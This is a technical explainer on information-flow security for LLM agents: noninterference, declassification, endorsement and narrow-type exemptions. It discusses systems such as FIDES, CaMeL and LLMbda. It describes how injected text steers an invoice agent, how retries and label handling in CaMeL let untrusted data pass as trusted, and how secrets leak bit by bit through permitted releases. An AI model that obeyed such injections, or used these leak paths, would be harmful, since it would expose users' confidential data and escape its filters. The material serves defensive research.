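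Other tasks can't avoid interference. Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if the same sequence of tool calls and the same final response would solve it whatever the stored data contained. Forwarding the top three emails qualifies because the calls can refer to the emails by name. "Create a calendar event if one of these emails asks for a meeting" does not qualify, because the agent must act differently depending on what the emails contain. For such tasks, FIDES lets the planner read a restricted answer, such as yes or no, and the policy then has to allow the data that much influence over the agent's actions.

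### Explicit and implicit flows

Secrets can reach an observer in two ways. In *Termination-Insensitive Noninterference Leaks More Than Just a Bit*, Askarov, Hunt and colleagues illustrate both with a secret variable H and a public variable L. The assignment `L := H` is an explicit flow because it copies the secret. The program `if H = 0 then L := 0 else L := 1` creates an implicit flow because the value of L shows which branch the program took, even though neither branch copies H.

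Agents create implicit flows whenever a secret affects their choice of action. Suppose the assistant opens a supplier's web page only when the agreed price is above $5,000. The request contains no part of the price, but a supplier who watches visits to that page learns whether the price is above $5,000.

Costa and colleagues prove a property called explicit secrecy, which rules out only the first kind of flow. It requires that if two starting states of the stored data agree on all public data, applying the steps the agent actually performed to each gives results that also agree on all public data. It does not cover whether the agent would have taken different steps if the secret had been different. In the web page example, visiting the page has the same public effect at every price, and so does not visiting it. The property therefore holds, even though the agent's choice between the two leaks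 information.

Costa and colleagues argue that full noninterference would be too restrictive, because it would essentially forbid the agent to call any tool that may write public data after a tool that may read secret data. Once the invoice assistant had looked up the agreed price, it could no longer email a supplier, even to confirm a delivery date. TaintDroid, a system for tracking private data on smartphones, also accepts a weaker guarantee than full noninterference.

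Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) object in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* that explicit secrecy is weakest where data and control are interchangeable, because an attacker can then leak data efficiently through control. This is often true of agents, since text that a model reads can determine its next action. The objection is weaker when the policy also requires every outgoing call to be trusted, because an attacker who can't steer the planner can't make it perform a long series of revealing actions. The user's own task may still leak something.

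Implicit flows are also hard to track correctly, because a program can reveal a secret by skipping a step. Garby and colleagues found this problem in CaMeL, an agent system in which a model writes a program and an interpreter labels the values as the program runs. CaMeL raises a variable's label when a branch that depends on a secret changes the variable. If the program skips the branch, the variable keeps its public label, even though its unchanged value reveals that the branch did not run.

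### A guarantee for every program in a language

Garby and colleagues address implicit flows with LLMbda, a small programming language for agents. Every value has a label, and so does the conversation with the model. The interpreter also keeps a label for the current point in the program, which records what data influenced the decisions that led there. A program can copy the conversation, let the model read untrusted text in the copy and then discard the copy, so the main conversation stays trusted. Any text returned from the copy keeps its label.

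One of their examples shows the effect of the extra label. A program tells the model that x is false. If a secret value is true, the program then tells the model that x is true. Finally, it asks the model for x. LLMbda stops the program at the second message, because the decision to send it depends on a secret and the conversation is public. If the secret is false, the program sends no second message and finishes.

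The program can therefore still leak one bit through whether it finishes. Termination-insensitive noninterference permits such leaks. For programs without randomness, it requires that if two runs differ only in protected inputs and both finish, their results look the same to the observer. It places no requirement on pairs in which one run does not finish.

Language models produce random outputs, so Garby and colleagues needed a probabilistic version of noninterference. They compare two runs that differ only in protected inputs. Each run gives a probability to every result the observer might receive, and these probabilities may add up to less than 100% because a run may never finish. The two sets of probabilities are *compatible* if a third set, adding up to no more than 100%, is at least as large as both for every result. Such a set exists if the larger of the two probabilities for each result,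 added up over all results, comes to no more than 100%.

Suppose the invoice assistant is equally likely to pay or hold a doubtful invoice when the delivery note is harmless. The table compares this with two possible effects of an injected note:

| Delivery note | Pay | Hold | No result | Compatible with the harmless case? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 50% | 50% | 0% | |
| Injected, case A | 50% | 0% | 50% | Yes: 50% + 50% = 100% |
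| Injected, case B | 70% | 0% | 30% | No: 70% + 50% = 120% |

In case A, the note's only effect is to stop runs that would have ended in a hold. In case B, it also turns some holds into payments, which violates the definition.

Garby and colleagues prove that every LLMbda program gives compatible probabilities for any two inputs that the observer can't tell apart. This holds whatever the model writes, even for agents that generate and run their own code. The proof uses a second, hypothetical way of running the program, which replaces a computation with an empty value as soon as its label exceeds what the observer may see. Since this version never uses the protected data, it gives the same probabilities for both inputs. It also finishes at least as often as the real program, so its probabilities are at least as large as those of either real run, which makes them the third set that the definition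 requires. The proof assistant Lean has checked the argument.

The theorem also limits how much the two runs can differ. The statistical distance between their results, which is half the sum of the differences in probability, is at most the average probability of getting no result. In case A, the distance and this limit are both 25%. If both runs always finish, the distance is zero, so the probabilities are identical.

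As with any label rule, the guarantee depends on correct labels. LLMbda also has a command for deliberately marking untrusted data as trusted, and the integrity guarantee doesn't cover programs that use it.

### Why one bit per run adds up

Accepting a leak of one bit seems reasonable when a program runs once. Birgisson and Sabelfeld, in *Multi-run security*, show what happens when an attacker can run it again with new input. In their examples, h is a secret, l is a public value that the attacker chooses, and the program either finishes or loops forever:

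| The program loops if | What repeated runs reveal |
|---|---|
| h is not zero | Whether h is zero, and nothing more |
| h equals l | All of h, by trying every value |
| h and l both have a 1 in some position when written in binary | All of h, one binary digit per run |

Termination-insensitive noninterference accepts all three programs. If the secret is a price in whole dollars below $8,192, the second program may take thousands of runs to reveal it, but the third takes 13 runs. In an experiment with a program certified by Jif, a tool that checks information flow in a version of Java, Birgisson and Sabelfeld extracted about one bit per second. At that rate, extracting a credit card number would take less than a minute.

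Agents often repeat runs automatically. Garby and colleagues point out that CaMeL's interpreter sits inside an ordinary retry loop that doesn't track labels. Whether the policy blocked an attempt can depend on a secret, but the loop starts the next attempt with no label recording that dependence. An attacker who can influence successive attempts could recover the secret one bit at a time. LLMbda's theorem covers a retry loop only if the developer writes the loop in LLMbda's own language, so that labels carry over between attempts.

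Retries can also damage integrity. In case A above, the injected note couldn't turn a hold into a payment. But if an outside loop restarts the assistant until it gets a result, only payments remain, and the probability of payment rises from 50% to 100%. Each run satisfies the definition, but the whole system lets the supplier decide the outcome.

Birgisson and Sabelfeld prevent most of this growth by not letting data that is both secret and attacker-controlled, labeled (untrusted, secret) in the lattice, affect whether a program finishes. Their rule rejects the second and third programs in the table and accepts the first, which reveals the same bit however often it runs. For an agent, a developer could also limit the number of retries. If an outsider learns only whether each attempt finished, ten attempts reveal at most ten bits.

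A single run can leak more than one bit if the program produces output along the way. Askarov and colleagues describe a program that counts upwards, printing each number publicly, and gets stuck when it reaches the secret. The last number it prints is the secret, yet tools such as Jif accept the program. They also prove that an attacker watching one run can't do much better than such a brute-force search, whose length doubles with each extra bit of the secret. The length of the search protects a long cryptographic key, but not a price or a four-digit code. Agents typically send messages before they finish, but LLMbda's theorem covers only the final result and conversation. Garby and colleagues list interaction with outside tools among the limitations of their model.

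### Agents that are supposed to disclose something

Noninterference also rules out agents that work as intended. Dongol gives the example of a calendar assistant that replies to anyone's meeting request with the user's availability. The reply depends on private data, so the assistant violates noninterference even though the user wants this disclosure.

Dongol's alternative, relative security, compares the agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and monitor but never obeys untrusted text. The agent is secure if an attacker can't use an injection to tell apart any two values of the user's data that they couldn't already tell apart through the reference agent. An injected "send your calendar" doesn't violate relative security, because an ordinary meeting request would have revealed the same information. If the agent also holds a password-reset code, an injection that makes it send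 the code does violate relative security, because no meeting request would make the reference agent do so.

Whether noninterference holds can depend on what the attacker observes. In another of Dongol's examples, a user approves the exact text of a reply, and an injection tells the agent to send a private value instead. The monitor blocks the injected message unless the private value equals the approved reply. In either case the attacker receives one message with the approved text, but it arrives one step earlier if the private value matches. An attacker who sees only the messages learns nothing, while one who can also time them learns whether the value matches.

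Relative security covers leaks but not other harmful actions, so a wrong payment that reveals nothing would pass. A monitor that blocks everything would also pass, because the reference agent has the same monitor. The comparison also requires a plan fixed before the agent reads any untrusted text. If a model chooses each call as it goes, there is no reference agent to compare it with, and someone has to specify which disclosures the policy allows.

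## Declassification and endorsement: two permissions that one exemption can grant

Many useful programs break noninterference on purpose, as Dongol's calendar assistant does. Sabelfeld and Sands give the examples of a program that publishes the average of a set of secret salaries and a login page that checks a password. The average depends on every salary. Even when the login page rejects a guess, the person guessing learns that the password is something else.

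Untrusted data also has to influence some protected decisions. The invoice assistant takes the order number from a supplier's email and uses it to choose which order to pay. Under strict noninterference, no invoice could cause a payment.

Researchers handle such cases with two deliberate exceptions to the label rules. Declassification lowers the data's confidentiality label so that more people may receive the data. Endorsement raises the data's integrity label so that the data may influence protected decisions. Both move data down the lattice, towards fewer restrictions, which ordinary computation never does.

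Askarov and Myers (2011), in *Attacker Control and Impact for Confidentiality and Integrity*, measure a release by the attacker's knowledge, which they define as the set of starting states that fit everything the attacker has observed. For a four-digit PIN, the set starts with 10,000 possibilities. A wrong guess leaves 9,999, and a right guess leaves one. Under noninterference the set never shrinks, but a declassification allows it to shrink at a chosen point.

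Separate releases can also reveal more together than anyone intended. *The Anatomy and Facets of Dynamic Policies* (Broberg, van Delft and Sands, 2015) describes a report that contains the average of Bob's and Carla's salaries. If someone later adds Bob's salary, a reader can calculate Carla's, even if Carla has withdrawn permission by then.

Endorsement can be limited to a single use. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a design in which a model may extract a value from untrusted text, but the value stays untrusted until ordinary trusted code has put it in a standard form and validated it against trusted data. The code then releases the value for use in one particular field. In the invoice assistant, such code could check that an order number belongs to an open order with that supplier, then allow the number only in the lookup. The paper calls such code a declassifier,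 although here it endorses the order number.

### What a skipped filter permits

An exemption can grant either permission without anyone changing a label. A leak filter checks outgoing text for confidential data. If some of that data is exempt, more people can receive it, so the exemption acts as a declassification. An injection filter checks incoming text for planted instructions. If a source is exempt, its text can influence the agent without the check that other text must pass, so the exemption acts as an endorsement.

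Some products combine the two filters. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces tiers for content filters and denied topics* (2025) describes a guardrail that can block prompt attacks and remove personal data. According to AWS's *Apply tags to user input to filter content*, developers can use tags to mark the parts of a prompt that the guardrail should process. If a developer turns on both filters but leaves a search result outside the tags, neither filter checks it. The guardrail may still remove personal data from the model's response, but by then an injection in the search result may have changed what the agent does.

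Now suppose that the invoice assistant has an injection filter on tool results and a leak filter on outgoing emails, and that both use the same list of trusted sources. The injection filter keeps raising false alarms about order records, so a developer adds the purchasing database to the list. This changes how the system treats two fields:

| Field | Correct label | Effective label after the change | Permission granted |
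|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed price | (trusted, secret) | (trusted, public) | Declassification |
| Supplier's delivery note | (untrusted, public) | (trusted, public) | Endorsement |

The developer wanted only to stop the false alarms, which at most called for an exemption from the injection filter. The combination is worse than either permission alone:

| Filters that skip the database | What can go wrong |
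|---|---|
| Injection filter only | A note can steer the assistant, but the leak filter still checks its emails for prices |
| Leak filter only | The assistant may reveal a competitor's price by mistake, but the injection filter still checks the notes |
| Both | A note can make the assistant email a competitor's prices, and neither filter checks for this |

Microsoft's default label for unlabeled tools, (trusted, public), grants both permissions in the same way. Systems with two-part labels, such as FIDES, let a developer grant only one by marking the database as trusted and leaving it secret.

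### How far secrecy and integrity mirror each other

Secrecy and integrity are both instances of noninterference (Barthe 2026, *Formalization of security*), so replacing "secret" with "untrusted" and "public" with "trusted" turns the secrecy rule into the integrity rule. Askarov and Myers extend this duality to the attacker by pairing attacker knowledge with attacker impact, which describes what the attacker can affect.

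Declassification and endorsement are dual but not always independent, because a release may depend on untrusted data. In an example from Askarov and Myers, a service holds old data and new data, and the new data is under embargo until a certain time. The program releases the new data if the time stated in the request is past the embargo. A requester who can choose the stated time can get the data early, so the data's secrecy depends on the integrity of that time. If the policy lets requesters choose any time in the past, the program can check that the stated time has passed, endorse it and then compare it with the embargo time.

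Sabelfeld and Sands describe other places where the duality is less useful:

- Untrusted data should not influence the decision to declassify. Swapping the terms gives a rule about secrets and endorsement, but a designer may prefer to keep untrusted data away from both decisions, because both are privileged operations.
- A secret can be safe because extracting it would take too long. It is less obvious what use there would be for a guarantee that untrusted data stays untrusted in any fast computation.

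The duality between confidentiality and integrity also complicates formal systems. Marshall (2023), in *Graded Modal Types for Integrity and Confidentiality*, tried to enforce both properties with one set of program types. Reversing the order of the security levels was not enough, and Marshall had to add a separate kind of annotation for integrity. *Security Properties through the Lens of Modal Logic* (2023) defines secrecy violations by the secret at the start of a flow and integrity violations by the trusted value at the end. Reproducing robust declassification required another version of integrity, defined by causes. Under robust declassification, an attacker who alters untrusted inputs learns no more than one who only watches.

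*The Duality of Information Flow* (Gouni, Pfenning and Aldrich, 2026) makes a different main distinction, between two kinds of tag in a programming language. One kind records what a result depends on, and the other forbids certain computations from using a piece of data or a function. For example, a tag on a neural network can forbid calls that depend on untrusted input while still allowing calls that depend on a password. The two kinds of tag can enforce both secrecy and integrity.

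Gouni and colleagues also dispute that practical programs require a weaker form of noninterference. In their system, a module can hide a result's dependence on a secret behind an abstract name, and the full noninterference theorem still holds. But a login page built this way would still tell people whether their guesses were right, and someone would still have to decide whether to allow that release of information.

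### Endorsing data without revealing it

LLMbda, the programming language for agents by Garby and colleagues, has an `endorse` command that changes only integrity. The programmer gives it a value and a target label. The result takes its integrity from the target and its confidentiality from the original value. LLMbda then joins this with the label of the current point in the program, written pc:

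new label = pc ⊔ (target's integrity, value's confidentiality).

Suppose the assistant has a summary labeled (untrusted, secret), based on the agreed price and a supplier's email. If a program endorses the summary with the target (trusted, public), the result is (trusted, secret), because `endorse` ignores the "public" part. But if untrusted data determined whether the program reached the command, pc is untrusted and so is the result. An injection therefore can't get data labeled trusted merely by making the model write code that contains `endorse`.

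Garby and colleagues prove that endorsement can't weaken the secrecy guarantee, a result they call insulated noninterference. It concerns an observer who can read all public data, both trusted and untrusted. If two runs differ only in their secrets, the observer's possible results have compatible probabilities, as defined in the previous section. This holds whatever untrusted inputs the attacker chooses and whatever the program endorses. Endorsement can't expose a secret because changing a value's integrity never changes whether this observer may read it. As before, a program can still leak secrets through whether a run finishes.

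The theorem needs labels with two independent parts, and the developer chooses how to divide them. Swapping the parts turns `endorse` into a declassification command that leaves the integrity guarantee intact. If the developer instead lets `endorse` change the whole label, the command can remove every restriction and the theorem guarantees nothing. The shared list of trusted sources has the same flaw, since one setting controls both permissions.

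The theorem also covers only one kind of permission at a time. In the embargo example, the program endorses the stated time and then uses it to decide whether to declassify the new data, so a careless endorsement would reveal a secret. Once an agent has any exemption from its leak filter, a developer can't assume that exemptions from the injection filter are harmless to secrecy.

### Four questions about a permission

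Sabelfeld and Sands classify declassification policies by four questions, which also work for endorsement:

- **What** information does the policy release?
- **Who** controls the release?
- **Where** in the system does the release happen?
- **When** may it happen?

A policy that controls only what is released, or only who chooses it, may leave a gap. Suppose a policy lets a shop log up to four digits of a customer's card number with each purchase, but doesn't restrict who chooses the digits. An attacker who can choose different digits each time can collect all 16 in four purchases.

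Sabelfeld and Sands leave out "how" because a combination of "what", "where" and "when" covers it. For example, if a program may release data only through a particular function, the policy can specify where that function appears in the code or what it reveals. They leave out "why" because the reason for a release depends on the application and is part of the design work done before coding. The reason for an exemption is still worth recording, because a later reviewer needs it to judge whether the exemption should continue.

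In their later paper, Broberg and colleagues found that the four questions overlap. "Where" and "when" often coincide, and "where" covers two largely unrelated things, a place in the code and a route between security levels. They propose asking the questions separately at three levels: which flows a policy can permit, what determines the flows it permits at the moment, and what controls changes to that decision. For the purchasing database, these would be the possible exemptions, the setting that turns one on, and the rules about who may edit the setting.

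*Agent libOS* (2026) describes a system for running agents and specifies its releases in unusual detail. Each release works once, for one actor, one payload and one destination, and is tied to particular versions of the source data and the policy. These limits settle all four questions for that release, but the system doesn't control what the recipient does with the data afterwards.

### Checking the rule itself

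A rule may address all four questions and still approve the wrong programs. Sabelfeld and Sands therefore propose several principles as "sanity checks" for definitions of secure declassification. Such a definition classifies programs as secure or insecure, much as an exemption rule determines whether an agent's actions are allowed or blocked. In the examples below, h is secret and l is public.

#### Semantic consistency

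Replacing code that contains no declassification with code that does the same thing should not change whether a program counts as secure. A definition called admissibility fails this check. Suppose the policy releases a secret `h` only through a function `f`, and `f` returns its input unchanged. Then `f(h)` and `h` produce the same value, but admissibility allows only `f(h)`.

Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL also fails, because it treats an untrusted value as trusted once a program inserts it into a string. Two programs that produce the same payment request can therefore get different verdicts, depending on how they assemble the text. A rule that keeps a value's label attached through every operation avoids this problem.

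#### Conservativity

A security definition that allows declassification should be equivalent to noninterference for programs that don't declassify anything. Noninterference "until", which protects data until certain conditions hold, is too strict to meet this requirement. It rejects `if h > h then l := 0` because its type checker treats the assignment to the public variable `l` as depending on the secret `h`. The program is harmless, since `h` can never be greater than itself and the assignment never runs.

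FIDES's explicit secrecy property has the opposite problem, because it permits the earlier price-dependent visit to a supplier's web page even if a developer grants no exemptions. Microsoft's default label has the same problem, because some data may already be exempt before the developer grants any exemptions. A simple test for this is to remove every exemption from the configuration and see whether anything still goes unchecked.

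#### Monotonicity of release

Adding a declassification to a secure program should not make it insecure, because a declassification permits something that the policy would otherwise forbid. More permissions should let more programs count as secure, with a weaker guarantee for each.

In the program `if h = 42 then [l := l] else l := l`, the brackets mark a declassification. Both branches leave l unchanged, so the program reveals nothing. But one version of intransitive noninterference, which allows secrets to become public only through a declassification step, assumes that an attacker can tell when such a step occurs. Under that definition, the program is insecure unless the brackets are removed.

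An agent's exemption rule can fail in a similar way. Suppose the assistant may send a supplier either an encrypted file or its key, but not both. If a developer marks an empty key field as a release, a rule that counts releases will block the file, even though the supplier never received a key. FIDES's label comparisons pass the check for a fixed sequence of calls, because marking a source as trusted can only make more of those calls acceptable. In a real run, though, the planner may then show that source's text to the model, which may request different calls.

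#### Non-occlusion

A permitted release should not hide another leak. Delimited release, which lets a program reveal only the values of expressions marked in its code, accepts this program:

`if true then l := h * h else l := declassify(h * h)`

The second branch never runs, but its mark permits the unmarked release in the first. *VERONICA* (2020) gives another example, where a policy permits the release of a person's day and month of birth but not the year. A program that releases the day only if the year is after 2000 also reveals something about the year. A rule that checks only whether each released value is permitted would accept this program.

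The invoice assistant would have the same problem if its leak filter exempted payment dates and it sent suppliers a date only when the agreed price was above $5,000. Every message would contain only permitted information, but sending it would reveal that the price was above $5,000. Garby and colleagues raise a related objection to an optional exemption in FIDES, which lets through data with few possible values, such as yes or no. An auditor can't tell from a single run whether such a value is the intended release or a real leak. Costa and colleagues left this exemption off in their evaluation.

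Researchers disagree about whether a definition can be shown to satisfy non-occlusion. *A New Enforcement on Declassification with Reachability Analysis* (2011) proves the three earlier checks for its own definition but argues that nobody can formally prove non-occlusion, because a proof would need an independent account of which leaks are legitimate, which the definition itself is supposed to provide. *Reconciling progress-insensitive noninterference and declassification* (2020) nevertheless concludes that its definition satisfies non-occlusion because of one clause, without which it would accept programs that leak through a loop before they reach a permitted release. Looking for such counterexamples is probably the most practical approach for exemptions as well.

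#### Trailing attacks

Adding an insecure program to the end of a secure one that finishes should not produce a secure program, provided that the added part uses new variables. This is a special case of non-occlusion. Sabelfeld and Sands illustrate it with a deliberately bad definition, "naive release", which accepts a program if any two runs either look the same to the observer or include at least one declassification. That definition accepts

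`l := declassify(h); l2 := h2`

even though nobody gave permission to release the second secret, h2. Naive release passes the first three checks, so they are not enough by themselves.

An agent fails this check if a user approves one disclosure and the application then turns off its leak filter for the rest of the session. The single-use releases in *Agent libOS* pass because they authorise nothing that comes later. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* guards against a similar problem. An agent may copy an email into a field for evidence, but the copy keeps the record of its origin, so the text is still untrusted if another agent with the power to act reads it later.

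Endorsement in LLMbda can spread further than the programmer intended. If a program endorses untrusted text and then has a model write code based on it, the new code runs in a trusted context and its own `endorse` commands take effect. Each command is permitted, but the first one lets the attacker influence the rest. Garby and colleagues suggest a stricter version that stops the program if it tries to endorse a value derived from an earlier endorsement.

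### Which definitions pass

Sabelfeld and Sands applied the first four checks to definitions from the research literature, along with naive release:

| Definition | Semantic consistency | Conservativity | Monotonicity | Non-occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial release: only a stated part of the secret | Pass | Pass | Not applicable | Pass |
| Delimited release: only marked expressions | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
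| Relaxed noninterference: only through listed functions | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Naive release | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Robust declassification | Partly | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Qualified robustness: robust declassification with endorsement | Partly | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Intransitive noninterference | Partly | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Admissibility | Fail | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Noninterference "until" | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
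| Noninterference "until", without its type checker | Partly | Pass | Fail | Fail |

"Partly" means that the definition is consistent only under unusual assumptions, usually about what an attacker can observe. For instance, robust declassification assumes that an attacker notices when a program assigns a public variable to itself, so it treats `l := l` differently from doing nothing. *VERONICA*, which is not in the table, passes every check except non-occlusion.

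Several of the failures are in definitions that Sabelfeld or Sands helped write, including delimited release and the version of intransitive noninterference in the table. They noticed some of these problems only when they applied the checks, which is good evidence that the checks help even experts.

Sabelfeld and Sands don't consider the checks necessary for every policy, because some policies deliberately depend on how a program is written and can't satisfy semantic consistency. They treat a failed check as a sign of a possible vulnerability, which the designer should either fix or justify. For an exemption, it matters whether the failure blocks too much or allows too much. A company might require all card numbers to pass through one approved masking function, and so reject other code that masks them equally well. That rule is inconsistent but safe. CaMeL's inconsistent treatment of strings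 is dangerous because it lets untrusted data pass as trusted.

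## What is exempted, and how much it can carry

An exemption can cover only some of the information from a source. The invoice assistant could tell a supplier that an invoice doesn't match the order without revealing the agreed price. It could also act on a yes-or-no answer taken from an email without reading the email. The exemption rule can specify exactly which information gets through, or limit only the amount.

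### Releasing part of a secret

Sabelfeld and Sands model what an observer knows by asking which values of a secret the observer can't tell apart. This gives an equivalence relation, which sorts the possible values into groups. The observer may learn which group the secret belongs to, but nothing more. For a secret whole number, three such relations are:

| Relation | Two values are in the same group if | What the observer may learn |
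|---|---|---|
| All | Always | Nothing |
| Parity | Both are even or both are odd | Whether the secret is even or odd |
| Id | They are equal | The whole secret |

As before, let s(m) be what the observer receives when the secret is m and the public inputs are fixed. A program releases at most the parity of its secret if

m mod 2 = n mod 2 implies s(m) = s(n)

for every two values m and n. A program that publishes the remainder after division by 4 fails this test, because 1 and 3 are both odd but give different results. A program that publishes nothing passes, since the policy only sets an upper limit. With All in place of Parity, the condition becomes noninterference. With Id, every program passes.

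A policy can also limit the number of groups without fixing what they are. If there are N groups, the observer learns at most log₂ N bits. Parity has two groups, so it releases one bit, but so does the answer to any other yes-or-no question about the secret.

The earlier rule lets a shop log up to four digits of a card number with each purchase, but it doesn't specify which ones. If it allowed only the *last* four, a hundred purchases would reveal no more than one purchase would. As written, it lets each log entry contain different digits, so four entries can reveal a whole 16-digit number. Ignoring the check digit, 10¹² card numbers match the first entry, 10⁸ match the first two, 10⁴ match the first three, and only one matches all four. In this attack, called laundering, the attacker uses a permitted release to extract more than the policy's author intended. Every entry complies with the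 rule, so a monitor that checks entries one at a time can't detect the attack. To prevent it, the shop has to specify which digits are logged or control who chooses them.

### Delimited release

Sabelfeld and Myers (2004), in *A Model for Delimited Information Release*, give a condition that rules out laundering within a single program. The programmer marks the expressions that the program may reveal. Take any two starting states, M₁ and M₂, that agree on all public data. The program satisfies delimited release if

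e(M₁) = e(M₂) for every marked expression e implies that the public results from M₁ and M₂ are the same,

provided that both runs finish. The condition uses the values that the marked expressions have at the start of the run.

Suppose a program is allowed to reveal the average of two salaries. In one starting state the salaries are 2 and 3, and in the other they are 3 and 2. The average is 2.5 in both, so the public results must match. A laundering program copies the first salary over the second and then publishes the average, which is now 2 in one state and 3 in the other. It fails the condition even though it publishes only the marked expression.

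An exemption for averages could have the same flaw in an agent. If the invoice assistant may publish the average price of any set of orders, it can choose a set of one order and publish that order's price. An exemption for the average over a fixed set, such as all of last year's orders, avoids this problem.

Sabelfeld and Myers also give an automatic check, which rejects any program that changes a variable before using it in a marked expression. The check is stricter than the definition, because it rejects a program that replaces a secret with its parity and then releases the result, even though that program reveals less than its marked expression allows.

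Delimited release does not account for how hard it is to recover a secret from a released value. If a function gives a different result for every secret, marking its result as releasable permits the program to publish the secret itself. This matters for exemptions that cover scrambled data. For example, a company might let its leak filter ignore hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from data. But if the hashed data are prices in whole dollars below $8,192, anyone who knows the hash function can compute all 8,192 fingerprints and find the price that matches.

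Delimited release also misses small leaks that add up over repeated runs. Sabelfeld and Myers describe an electronic wallet that reveals whether it holds enough money for a purchase. A program that repeats this check with carefully chosen prices recovers the whole balance, one bit at a time. Delimited release rejects this program because the program itself changes the price between checks. With an agent, however, the new prices can come from outside. Suppose the assistant tells suppliers whether a quote is below the highest price the company would accept. Each reply reveals one permitted comparison, so each run satisfies delimited release. But a supplier who keeps submitting quotes can find that price by halving the range each time.

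### Exempting a value because its type is narrow

Agent designers often can't specify in advance which part of a text is safe to use, because the text could contain anything. Some systems therefore exempt a value if its type allows few possible values.

Costa and colleagues build this into the labels of FIDES, their planner that hides untrusted text in variables. They order types by how much information each can carry:

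Boolean ⊑ enumeration ⊑ string.

A Boolean is true or false, an enumeration is a choice from a fixed list, and a string can be any text. FIDES adds the type to each label, so a yes-or-no answer from a public but untrusted email has the label (untrusted, public, Boolean). When FIDES combines two values, it joins their types as well as their security labels. A policy can then let an untrusted Boolean influence a consequential action while still blocking an untrusted string.

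The planner gets such a value from a quarantined model. The earlier request to create a calendar event if one of the user's emails asks for a meeting works as follows:

1. The planner fetches the emails, which FIDES stores in a variable.
2. The planner asks the quarantined model whether any email requests a meeting. Constrained decoding, which prevents a model from producing output outside a given format, restricts the answer to a Boolean.
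3. The planner reads the Boolean.
4. If the answer is yes, the planner asks the quarantined model to extract the event details into another variable, which the planner doesn't read.
5. The planner passes that variable to the calendar tool.

Only one bit from the emails influences the planner's choice of action. But the event details are still untrusted and could be long, so whoever wrote the email may control the title and the guest list. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) notes the same limitation in a related design, where an injection in calendar data can't redirect an email but can change its contents.

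In LLMbda, the programming language by Garby and colleagues, a function called `bounded_endorse` raises a value's integrity label only if the value is on a fixed list. The function first makes an endorsed copy of the value and compares the copy with the list. If it finds a match, it returns the trusted copy. Otherwise it returns the untrusted original, which any tool that requires trusted input will reject. The function endorses the copy before checking it because a check on the original would depend on untrusted data, and LLMbda would then treat everything that followed from the check as untrusted, including the endorsed value.

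Garby and colleagues put the limit at log₂ n bits for a list of n values, but they have not yet proved it formally. A cautious count would include rejection as another outcome, because a rejection can affect what the agent does next. A list of eight values then has nine outcomes and carries about 3.2 bits instead of 3.

Both designs require a trusted source for the list of options. If a program built the list from folder names in a supplier's email, the supplier could write an instruction as one of the options.

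### Which systems used narrow types in their tests

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, travel, banking and messaging tasks with matching injection attacks. They left out constrained decoding because most of the tasks didn't need it. But they classified more than 40% of the banking and messaging tasks as requiring the agent to act differently depending on the data, which is what constrained decoding is for.

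Garby and colleagues tested their agent on the banking tasks with ordinary endorsement. The bounded version would have rejected the account numbers and payment amounts that the agent had to read from files, because these don't come from a short fixed list.

Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, did test narrow types. In their design, a quarantined model reads the untrusted text and may pass only integers, decimal numbers, Booleans and enumerations to the model that chooses actions. They built three agents, each with and without this protection:

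| Task | What the quarantined model passes on | Tasks completed without → with protection | Successful attacks without → with protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | Two scores from 0 to 10 for each customer review | 21.8% → 22.4% | 31.7% → 0% |
| Scheduling a meeting | A list of possible time slots | 90% → 91% | 63% → 0% |
| Fixing a software bug | A bug category, the scale of the fix and a list of places in the code | 68.3% → 45% | 98.9% → 0% |

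The shopping and scheduling agents needed little from the text, so they lost no measurable performance. The bug-fixing agent did worse because the wording of a report often helps explain the fault. The attacks were instructions hidden in reviews, emails and bug reports. Jacob and colleagues did not count false information as prompt injection, so the zero attack success rates don't show that the shopping agent can resist a fake review with a high score.

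### Adding up the bits

A Boolean carries 1 bit, and a choice from eight options carries 3, because 2³ = 8. The bits add up when an agent reads several answers, so 18 such choices can carry 54 bits, which is enough to convey a 16-digit card number (about 53 bits). A limit of 3 bits per call therefore protects the card number only if there is also a limit on the number of calls.

Structured answers can carry more than they appear to. The bug-fixing agent describes each place in the code with a file number, a start line, an end line and one of eight roles. In a project of 4,096 files with 1,024 lines each, one description can carry up to 12 + 10 + 10 + 3 = 35 bits. Ten could carry 350 bits, enough for 50 characters of plain text at 7 bits each. Jacob and colleagues limit the length of such lists for this reason. Integers also need a range, because a score from 0 to 10 carries about 3.5 bits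 but an integer of 100 digits carries over 330.

A budget for the whole session limits the total. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *MNC*, describe one for private information that agents send to each other. Their protocol sets a maximum risk ε for each message and a maximum total B. The charge for a message d after a history H is

max(0, risk(H followed by d) − risk(H)).

If the risk estimate is accurate, the protocol counts a message as zero when it repeats something the recipient already knows, but it can give an innocuous message a high value if that message completes a pattern. A simple bit count would give both the same value. The disadvantage is that the protocol depends on a risk estimate, which may be wrong, whereas the number of options in a list is certain.

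When no useful message fits the budget, the protocol can ask the user, refuse, or have a trusted intermediary do the private computation. A refusal may also reveal information, so one simulated attacker in the evaluation could observe failures and budget decisions.

Choosing the size of the budget is difficult. *Answer-Only Disclosure* (2026) tests a leakage ledger for a small local model that works with private documents and gets help from a cloud model. The ledger measures leakage in nats, each worth about 1.44 bits. The researchers planted a secret six-digit code in the documents and asked for it 48 times. Without a budget, the system revealed the code 46 times. One way of applying the budget stopped every leak at both 4 and 16 nats. But the theoretical limit on the probability of a leak was 0.34 at 4 nats, and there was no limit at 16 nats because the code contains only 13.8 nats. Without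 a budget, the median answer used 10 nats, and two-thirds of answers used at most 16. A budget that allowed most ordinary answers was therefore too large to guarantee the code's safety.

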